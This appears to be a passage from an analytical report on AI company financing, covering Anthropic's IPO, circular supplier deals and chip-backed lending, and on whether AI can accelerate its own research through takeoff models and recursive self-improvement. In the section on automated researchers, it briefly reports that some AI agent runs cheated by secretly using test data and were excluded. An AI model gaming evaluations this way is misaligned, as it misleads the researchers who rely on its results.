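The listing on 19 November raised about another $79 billion before fees. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that the company sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had first proposed. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic gave up about 5% of the company for enough money to meet a year of commitments. If investors had valued it at half as much, it would have given up about 10% to raise the same amount. Borrowing had become expensive, and selling shares let Anthropic avoid adding to the $6.2 billion it already owed. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according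 to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so new investors were willing to pay even more.

OpenAI depends more heavily on outside money. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and doesn't plan to list until 2027. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that sum included deals that were not yet binding. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was targeting about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

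### Following Amazon's money

Some of the outside money comes from companies that sell compute. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.

Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic is a clear example. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Amazon would invest $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion more as Anthropic reached agreed milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years at AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

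Suppose Amazon invests one dollar in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it at AWS, and the compute costs AWS 65 cents to provide. Amazon has its dollar back, has spent 65 cents on chips, power and staff, and owns a dollar's worth of Anthropic. In effect, it has exchanged compute for shares. It also reports a dollar of cloud revenue and 35 cents of profit, although no money has come in from anyone outside the two companies.

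That loop can account for at most $25 billion of the $100 billion deal. The other $75 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors. The AWS pledge costs an average of $10 billion a year, which Anthropic's customers pay it in about eight weeks at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic could therefore afford this contract without Amazon's investment, though it has many other contracts to pay for.

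Amazon hasn't paid the full $25 billion either. *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a July quarterly report in which Amazon had $15 billion left to invest, which implies it had paid about $10 billion. The offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing counts as one, Anthropic has until May 2029 to earn the rest.

### The chip makers' deals with OpenAI

Headlines about circular deals often add up sums that nobody has paid and that may never be due:

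| Deal | Headline figure | Main condition | What became firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $25 billion | Milestones, for $20 billion of it | About $10 billion paid by July 2026 |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | OpenAI installs 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | A separate $30 billion share purchase, agreed in February 2026 |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Up to 160 million AMD shares | OpenAI buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD's share price rises | No cash from AMD |

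Nvidia had signed only a letter of intent to invest the $100 billion. It would have paid in stages as OpenAI installed each gigawatt, so the investment would have closely followed OpenAI's purchases. The $30 billion was part of an ordinary funding round and did not depend on those installations. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

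AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it buys chips, and the last stage requires AMD's share price to reach $600. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell them to help pay for the chips. The warrants work like a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for, because each new share reduces their percentage of the company.

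### How much of the money comes from customers?

Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in each of two AI developers, and each spends it on the chip maker's products. One developer has $5 billion of revenue and covers its costs. It would probably have bought most of the chips anyway, so the chip maker has mainly taken on a share of the developer's risk in return for a share of any profit. The other developer has $100 million of revenue, so without the investment it could have bought at most a tenth of the chips. In that case, the chip maker's sales figures make demand look much stronger than it is.

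A developer therefore depends on outside investment for any spending its customers couldn't support on their own. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic brought in $1.17 for each dollar of adjusted costs and OpenAI brought in 48 cents. On this measure, Anthropic's customers covered its running costs, but not the deposits and equipment it needs for growth. More than half of OpenAI's spending relied on money from investors, whether or not those investors were also suppliers. OpenAI's $10 billion of quarterly revenue is evidence of real demand, but that revenue alone doesn't support its present chip purchases.

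Even revenue can overstate final demand. Some token buyers are start-ups that pay with investors' money and might stop buying if that funding ended. None of the companies publishes how much of its revenue comes from such customers.

A supplier that owns shares in its customer can also lose twice, even when the demand is real. If Anthropic got into difficulty, Amazon would lose both a large customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that one company can finance a project, supply it and buy its services, which makes it hard to tell who would ultimately bear a loss.

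### The telecom precedent

Critics often compare these deals with vendor financing around 2000, when makers of telecom equipment lent young network companies the money to buy it. Lucent, one of the largest makers, had promised about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees by September 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to a single customer, WinStar, which went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused it more money. As investors stopped funding companies like WinStar, Lucent lost money on its loans and made fewer sales, and its revenue fell by more than half in two years.

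Lucent's customers borrowed to build networks that too few people paid to use, and much of the fibre laid in those years carried no traffic. AI chips, by contrast, were so scarce for most of 2026 that renters competed for old ones. Amazon also bought a stake in Anthropic, whereas Lucent made loans. A young company has to repay a loan on a fixed date, which can push it into bankruptcy, but it never has to repay its shareholders.

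One of Anthropic's other arrangements looks more like Lucent's. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, has guaranteed $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying the lease, Broadcom could have to repay lenders just as its chip sales were falling. Lucent took the same kind of risk when it guaranteed its customers' debts. But Anthropic's annualized revenue is about twice the leasing company's debt, so the lenders have far better reason to expect repayment than WinStar's did.

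### Borrowing for data centres and chips

Hyperscalers have paid for most of the AI build-out from their own profits, but they increasingly borrow too. In December 2025 the Bank of England expected outside finance, mostly debt, to pay for about half of $5 trillion of AI spending over five years, according to The Edge Singapore. That is about $500 billion of outside finance a year.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

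The Bank also put hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. This total covers what they owe, what they have agreed to buy or lease, and what they might have to pay under guarantees, not expected losses. Adding Anthropic's $895.4 billion to it would probably count some data centres twice, once as a hyperscaler's commitment to pay for the building and again as Anthropic's commitment to pay for the compute inside.

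The Bank thinks spillovers to other markets have been limited so far, but that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world. Lenders already charge weaker AI borrowers higher rates. Higher rates make compute more expensive. In the earlier calculation, an H100 owner who needed a 15% return had to charge $1.68 an hour. An owner who needed 20% would have to charge $1.89, or 12% more.

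Companies with weaker credit can borrow against the chips themselves. Usually a separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to a developer, and the rent repays the lenders. If the developer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a 2025 loan of $5 billion to xAI, now part of SpaceX. If xAI defaulted, the lenders could take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs and rent it out until they had recovered their money.

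Lenders might struggle to rent out chips they take over. McNulty points out that about 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year and that a cluster needs a skilled team to keep it running, while lenders have neither the staff nor a clear view of the cluster's condition. They would also be most likely to receive the chips during a glut, when other owners were trying to rent theirs out too.

The share of the chips' value that lenders will advance makes a large difference to how much compute a borrower can buy:

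chips bought = borrower's own money / (1 − advance rate)

A company with $2 billion of its own can buy $10 billion of chips if lenders advance 80% of the price. If they advance only 50%, it can buy $4 billion, or 60% less, even if its customers want just as much compute as before.

Nvidia has tried to make such loans easier to get. In August 2026 it reached agreements in principle with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026). But Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported in October that banks and investors value the chips less as collateral than Nvidia does. A lower valuation reduces the amount they will lend, even at the same advance rate.

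### If revenue growth halved

Fixed commitments make a developer's finances very sensitive to its growth rate. The table below starts from Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. It assumes that costs other than compute take a third of revenue, about the same share as in the third quarter excluding the donation charges. It also assumes that Anthropic cancels nothing and buys no compute beyond its commitments, which cost $69.8 billion in the first year and $116 billion in each of the next two. The figures show what is left after all costs, rounded to the nearest billion.

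| Annual revenue growth | First year | Second year | Third year | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $21 billion | $65 billion | $246 billion | $331 billion |
| 50% | −$2 billion | −$14 billion | $36 billion | $20 billion |
| 25% | −$13 billion | −$46 billion | −$28 billion | −$87 billion |
| 0% | −$25 billion | −$71 billion | −$71 billion | −$167 billion |
| −25% | −$36 billion | −$91 billion | −$97 billion | −$224 billion |

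If Anthropic's growth fell from 100% a year to 50%, it could still pay its bills, but its three-year surplus would shrink from $331 billion to $20 billion. Without new investment, it would have little left to spend on more compute. Investors would probably also value the company much less, so Anthropic would have to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raised.

The earlier reserves and the money from the listing come to about $226 billion. With no revenue growth, they would last until about mid-2030. If revenue fell by a quarter each year, they would be almost gone after three years. Anthropic might then cancel the contracts it can leave, which would help it but shift the shortfall to suppliers that had borrowed to build the capacity.

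Smaller companies would run into trouble sooner. Brokers have already told The Information that some AI start-ups seem to have committed to more servers than they need. When those companies sublet their servers, they add to the supply and push rents down, as has happened with some chips since the autumn. Lower rents reduce the value of chips used as collateral, so lenders may lend less to the next borrower. A developer with spare cash could rent extra compute more cheaply, but it would still have to pay for compute it had already ordered under a take-or-pay contract.

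## Can AI improve AI without buying more compute?

A developer can also get a better model from the chips it already has, by finding a better way to use them. AI models increasingly help with that search, which gives a shorter route than the one through customers and investors:

capability → better methods → capability

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. On a $200 million training run, that would save about $2 million. Better methods also let the same chips run more AI systems that do research, and these may find further improvements. If each round of gains came faster than the last, capability could accelerate even if the company bought no more chips.

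Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. People disagree about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. A larger research staff could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test promising ideas at full scale. As Magic found, gains in tiny models often don't carry over to big ones.

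### How much can research labour do on its own?

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. All three start at 1, and the weight γ is compute's initial share of research spending. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

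Suppose compute and labour have equal shares and σ is 0.5. The function then simplifies to:

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With unlimited labour, 0.5/L falls to zero. If compute stays at 1, research output is 1/0.5, or 2. A laboratory with a million AI researchers would therefore make discoveries at most twice as fast as before. The table compares this with higher elasticities, keeping compute fixed and the shares equal:

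| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on how much extra labour alone can raise output, but the ceiling can be too high to matter. With equal shares for labour and compute, it is 16 times the starting output at an elasticity of 0.8, and 512 times at 0.9. The ceiling also depends on compute's share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest was compute and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited labour would raise output by only half.

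AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. If a lab moves a fifth of its experimental compute to running them, the ceiling in the first example falls from 2 to 1.6. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so it evidently thinks this use of compute is worthwhile.

Human labour could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and people have to do the ones AI can't. Running more copies of the same AI system eventually adds little, because the human tasks limit progress. A more capable system can take over some of those tasks. However, the model leaves out shortages of experimental compute, so it can't show whether a more capable system would overcome them.

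### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs must be easy to substitute:

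ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The first version measures research compute in FLOP. The second measures it in experiments near the size of the company's leading models. Those models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The table gives the estimated elasticity for each version, with standard errors in brackets.

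| Data | Compute in FLOP | Compute in frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

An elasticity of 2.58 would let AI labour speed up research without limit, while at zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more frontier experiments. The theory doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the negative estimates are close enough to zero that chance could explain them.

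The estimates in both columns have serious weaknesses. In the first, changing how compute prices are measured brings the elasticity below 1, though with equal shares an elasticity of 0.89 would still put the ceiling at around 300 times the starting output. In the second, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments each company could run, which is one of the quantities they needed to observe. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

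The estimates describe human researchers, and AI researchers might use compute differently. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size could reliably predict the full-size result, the same compute would be enough for 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this multiplier as fixed, but if AI got better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, it could speed up research even at an elasticity of zero.

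### Does each discovery make the next one harder?

Even unlimited research labour might not produce accelerating progress, because the easiest discoveries usually come first. If A is algorithmic efficiency, the same model describes its growth as:

change in A per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, constant research output improves efficiency by the same percentage every year, and if φ is lower, the percentage shrinks as ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research output only doubles the rate of discovery.

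When σ is below 1, F stops growing near its ceiling, so progress keeps accelerating only if φ is above 1. A human staff of constant size would then produce accelerating progress too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. When σ is above 1 and AI does most of the research, F grows roughly in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if φ + λ is above 1, or equivalently if this return to research is above 1:

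return to research = λ / (1 − φ)

The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months:

| φ | λ | Return to research | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the bottom row, the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for it.

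Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for AI to improve AI without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same estimates imply progress would not accelerate if research effort stayed fixed. Each gain in software makes the next one harder, so Eth and Davidson's case for acceleration depends on AI adding more labour as it improves. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the size of the first speed-up and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Both papers rely heavily on figures that Tamay Besiroglu and others published in 2024, so the follow-up isn't independent support for the estimated returns.

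Another way to estimate the return is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort during a period of steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of exactly 1, the borderline between slowing down and speeding up. If research effort tripled but efficiency grew only 2.5-fold a year, the return would be 0.83, and if efficiency grew tenfold, it would be 2.1. Published estimates of efficiency growth include all three rates, so we can't use them to determine which row of the table is closest to reality.

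### A threshold measured in capability points

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to estimate σ by asking how much each improvement in AI raises research output. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

A unit of efficiency here is a 2.7-fold improvement, because the formula uses natural logarithms. They estimate that one unit adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or 15 points for a tenfold improvement. With a return of 1, each ECI point therefore has to raise research output by about 15%. That threshold would rise to almost 30% if a tenfold improvement added only 8 points, as extra compute did in the Llama 3.1 family.

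One estimate of how close current AI comes to the threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. That is probably an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them and because engineering is only part of research. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

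But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI might also speed up only the parts of research where a computer can check the result. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute. If AI cut the compute for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency would only double. Further gains would have to come from the other step, so progress would speed up briefly and then slow down. Better methods may also need larger training runs to show their full benefit, in which case a laboratory with fixed compute couldn't use everything its AI researchers discovered.

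### Code written and progress made

AI laboratories report several measures, and the largest numbers are for the amount of code. Anthropic said in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that its engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

| What people measured | Reported increase |
|---|---|
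| Code per engineer at Anthropic | About 8-fold |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity | About 4-fold |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity, in a METR survey | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Speed of capability gains at Anthropic | About 2-fold |

Even if all the extra code were useful, making coding eight times as fast would double research output only if coding had taken up 57% of the work. At the ordinary companies that Chen and Stratton studied, the extra code hardly increased the amount of finished work. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who thinks the big AI companies are joining a "hype train" about self-improvement.

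The last row of the table comes closest to measuring progress itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval: 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

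If AI caused just over half of a doubling in the pace of progress, the pace without AI would have been about 1.5 times what it was before. AI itself would then have sped up progress by about a third, far less than the eightfold rise in code suggests. Anthropic's compute was also growing, and its quarterly compute expense rose about sixfold between early 2025 and mid-2026. METR's finding is good evidence that AI speeds up research at a company whose compute is also growing fast, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the supply of new chips stopped.

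### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has told investors that it intends to go much further. Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core business plan, and reports that Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage in which AI agents build and train new models themselves.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of progress doubles, provided that AI, as opposed to extra staff or compute, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

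On 2 November 2026 the prospectus warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a new version eight days later said Anthropic had met it, a judgment based on what the company expects from future models, not on what it has seen from current ones. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. That statement is compatible with the new prospectus because it concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns the company's future rate of progress.

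Forecasts make sense here because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and METR says that Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing some of the forecasts. The earlier data were close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

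### Automated researchers and the price of an experiment

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. These included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them out and shared the results. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and rejected any method that made it significantly worse at general tasks.

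The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues excluded the agents' runs that involved cheating, such as secretly using test data, which were about 2.4% of the total.

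Cheap experiments were essential to this success. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. At the late-November rent of $6.53 an hour for an H200, training 150 models for half an hour each would cost about $490. If each experiment instead needed 1,000 H200s for a week, it would cost $1.1 million, and 150 would cost $165 million. The agents' low cost would then hardly affect the total, and the laboratory would need researchers who could tell in advance which few experiments were worth running.

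Evidence on whether models have this judgement is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with papers that people went on to write. Experts who didn't know the source judged the AI proposals that didn't match any later human work to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than the ideas in comparable human papers. The human ideas had an advantage because they had already led to finished papers.

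*TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement separately from programming skill. Its human experts work with a fixed compute budget and have the same AI model write their code, so their results depend mainly on which experiments they choose and how they interpret them. Differences in judgement become very expensive when experiments are large. If a person's ideas succeeded 20% of the time and a model's 10%, each success in the $1.1 million experiments would cost an average of $5.5 million of compute with the person choosing and $11 million with the model, even if the model's own work were free.

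## Is the loop closed, and what limits its speed?

A developer that uses AI to find better methods still needs chips to test them on, and somebody has to pay for the chips. Whether AI can fund its own improvement therefore depends on the whole cycle of money, compute and capability. People who call this cycle a closed loop can mean any of three things. The loop is self-supporting if revenue covers the compute used in the same period. It is self-financing if revenue also pays for growth in compute, including deposits and equipment. It is self-accelerating if each cycle makes the next one faster.

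Anthropic's loop has been self-supporting since the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue first exceeded its compute expense. OpenAI's revenue was less than its compute spending in 2025 and covered less than half of the company's total costs in the third quarter of 2026.

Neither company finances its own growth at the present pace. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted margin of 15% and spent 58% of its revenue on compute. If it pays a fifth of each year's compute bill a year early, that margin can fund compute growth of up to about 129% a year. If suppliers want a fifth of a four-year contract upfront, the limit falls to 32%. Anthropic's quarterly compute expense more than tripled in the nine months to September, though higher prices account for some of that.

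The evidence on whether the loop is speeding itself up is mixed. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, probably with AI's help, but growth in the supply of new AI chips has slowed since 2023.

### A small model of the loop

A simple model can show what self-acceleration would require. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its main quantities well. Suppose a company with K units of compute earns revenue proportional to K^t, and spends a fixed share of it on new compute each year. If it buys N units, the price of each is proportional to N^f, so the total cost is proportional to N^(1 + f). Setting the cost equal to the money available gives:

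N = constant × K^(t / (1 + f))

growth rate = N / K = constant × K^(t / (1 + f) − 1)

The growth rate rises with K only if t is greater than 1 + f. A company that has doubled its compute must buy twice as many chips to keep growing at the same rate. Those chips cost 2^(1 + f) times as much, and its revenue is 2^t times as high.

The exponent f is the inverse of the supply elasticity, so an elasticity of 5 corresponds to f = 0.2 and an elasticity of 2 to f = 0.5. The table starts with a company that adds 100% to its compute in a year, and gives its annual growth once it has ten times as much compute:

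| Revenue exponent t | Constant chip price (f = 0) | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% | 46% | 34% |
| 1 | 100% | 68% | 46% |
| 1.3 | 200% | 121% | 74% |

Even the company with t = 1.3 slows down if chip prices rise steeply enough.

A company that uses extra compute only to sell more of the same tokens to the same customers has a t below 1, because it has to cut its price to sell them. If the price elasticity of demand is e, then t is 1 − 1/e, so t = 0.8 corresponds to an elasticity of 5. t can be above 1 only if extra compute also makes the models more valuable. That could happen if a better model became reliable enough for customers to stop checking its work.

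Better methods make the condition easier to meet. Suppose revenue depends on effective compute, and that efficiency grows in proportion to K^h as the company expands. The loop then accelerates if:

t × (1 + h) > 1 + f

With f at 0.2, efficiency has to improve about 1.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute if t is 1, and 3.2-fold if t is 0.8. If methods improve threefold a year while training compute grows fivefold, efficiency improves 4.8-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, which is enough in both cases. But this assumes that competition doesn't force the company to pass the benefit on to customers.

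### Why a ratio above 1 doesn't settle the matter

The revenue-to-compute ratio is total revenue divided by total spending on compute, while t describes how revenue changes as compute grows. Suppose two companies each spend $100 on compute and earn $200. Both then double their compute at an unchanged price. The company with t = 0.8 earns $348, so its ratio falls from 2 to 1.74. The company with t = 1.3 earns $492, so its ratio rises to 2.46. If the first company kept expanding, its ratio would fall to 1 at 32 times its original compute.

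A better test is whether the ratio rises as the company spends more. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said that its compute grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Briefly's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money* reports that she also said revenue grew tenfold, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. The $20 billion is apparently an annualised figure, because OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $13.1 billion. Taken at face value, Friar's figures imply a t of 1.02.

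But the models also improved in those two years, and many people tried AI for the first time. If methods became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew about 86-fold, and the exponent on effective compute was only 0.52. Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers faster. If OpenAI was turning away business for lack of chips, 0.52 is too low.

Estimates from Anthropic's accounts are even less stable. Comparing growth in revenue with growth in compute expense gives an estimate of t / (1 + f), because the expense already includes higher prices. A value above 1 would mean acceleration. The estimate is 1.8 between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 0.67 between the second and third. A new model, a costly short-term lease or a shift of chips into research can change the estimate that much within a quarter, so neither value is a reliable indicator of the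 long-run trend.

### How long does a turn take?

The model gives growth per year, but a company can't always reinvest its revenue within a year. If each turn of the loop doubles compute, the length of the turn sets the annual growth rate:

| Length of a turn | Annual growth | Time until compute is 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 6.6 years |
| 18 months | 59% | 10 years |
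| 3 years | 26% | 20 years |

Investors speed up the loop by paying for data centres before the revenue arrives, so that several turns of the loop overlap. A developer that waited to earn the money for each step before starting it might need two and a half years per turn: two years to build a data centre, three months to train a model and three months to sell it widely. OpenAI's compute, measured in gigawatts, grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. To match that pace, each two-and-a-half-year turn would have to multiply compute by about 17, and no developer's revenue could pay for such a jump.

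The steps in one turn of the loop take very different amounts of time. The table lists the slowest first, but the ranges for adoption and research are so wide that their positions are a matter of judgement. The last column is an inference from the current market.

| Step | Time needed | Likely next limit if this step became easy |
|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | Up to about two and a half years | Chips, especially their memory |
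| New chip factories | About two years | Power and buildings |
| Adoption | A day for a coding agent, possibly years for insurance claims | Chips to serve the new customers |
| Research | Days for a small test, about two years for some pretraining work | Compute for large experiments |
| Training | About three months for a large pretraining run | Chips to serve the new model |

*GATE* (2025) cites a 2021 source that put the time from construction to production for factories at 1.6 to 2.2 years.

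The slowest step doesn't always limit growth. An electrical transformer takes more than two years to arrive, but it causes no delay if the data centre's developer ordered it early enough. Memory is the tightest limit now. If its makers caught up with demand, some companies would probably have chips but not enough power or building space to run them. If power and buildings became plentiful too, the rent for a chip would fall towards the cost of owning one, and growth would depend on how quickly customers found profitable uses for the compute.

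Faster research would produce better methods, which work on chips that are already running. A developer can install new software across its data centres far faster than it can build another data centre, so a research loop could run much faster than one that depends on factories and customers.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Several economists and AI researchers have built much larger models of these feedbacks. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized it.

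The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the more capable AI, and Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, with a plausible range from ten times to 100 million times. The speed depends on three things that multiply together:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

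*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, distinguishes feedback through money from feedback through hardware. AI that automates more tasks has more economic impact, which attracts investment in better AI. It also speeds up chip design, which makes compute cheaper.

In the full simulation, AI takes about 12 years to cross the gap with human investment alone. Automating research and the wider economy cuts this to about five. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, and the median was about three years. The crossing took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

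Some of Davidson's assumptions about growth already look too slow. He assumed that worldwide spending on compute would double about every three years once investors recognised AI's potential. Epoch AI's figures for the growth of computing power and of performance per dollar imply that spending on AI chips has been doubling about every 16 months. Davidson also assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years, while the standard estimate for language models is about eight months. According to the report, faster software progress would bring full automation two to five years closer.

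The model leaves out other things that could make the real process slower, namely delays between developing an AI system and using it, and shortages of training data. It also doesn't calculate whether investors would make a profit. Davidson assumes how fast spending grows, and describes this part of the model as "hacky". The model can therefore be used to estimate how fast capability might grow if the money kept coming, but not whether the loop is self-financing.

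### GATE and the value of automation

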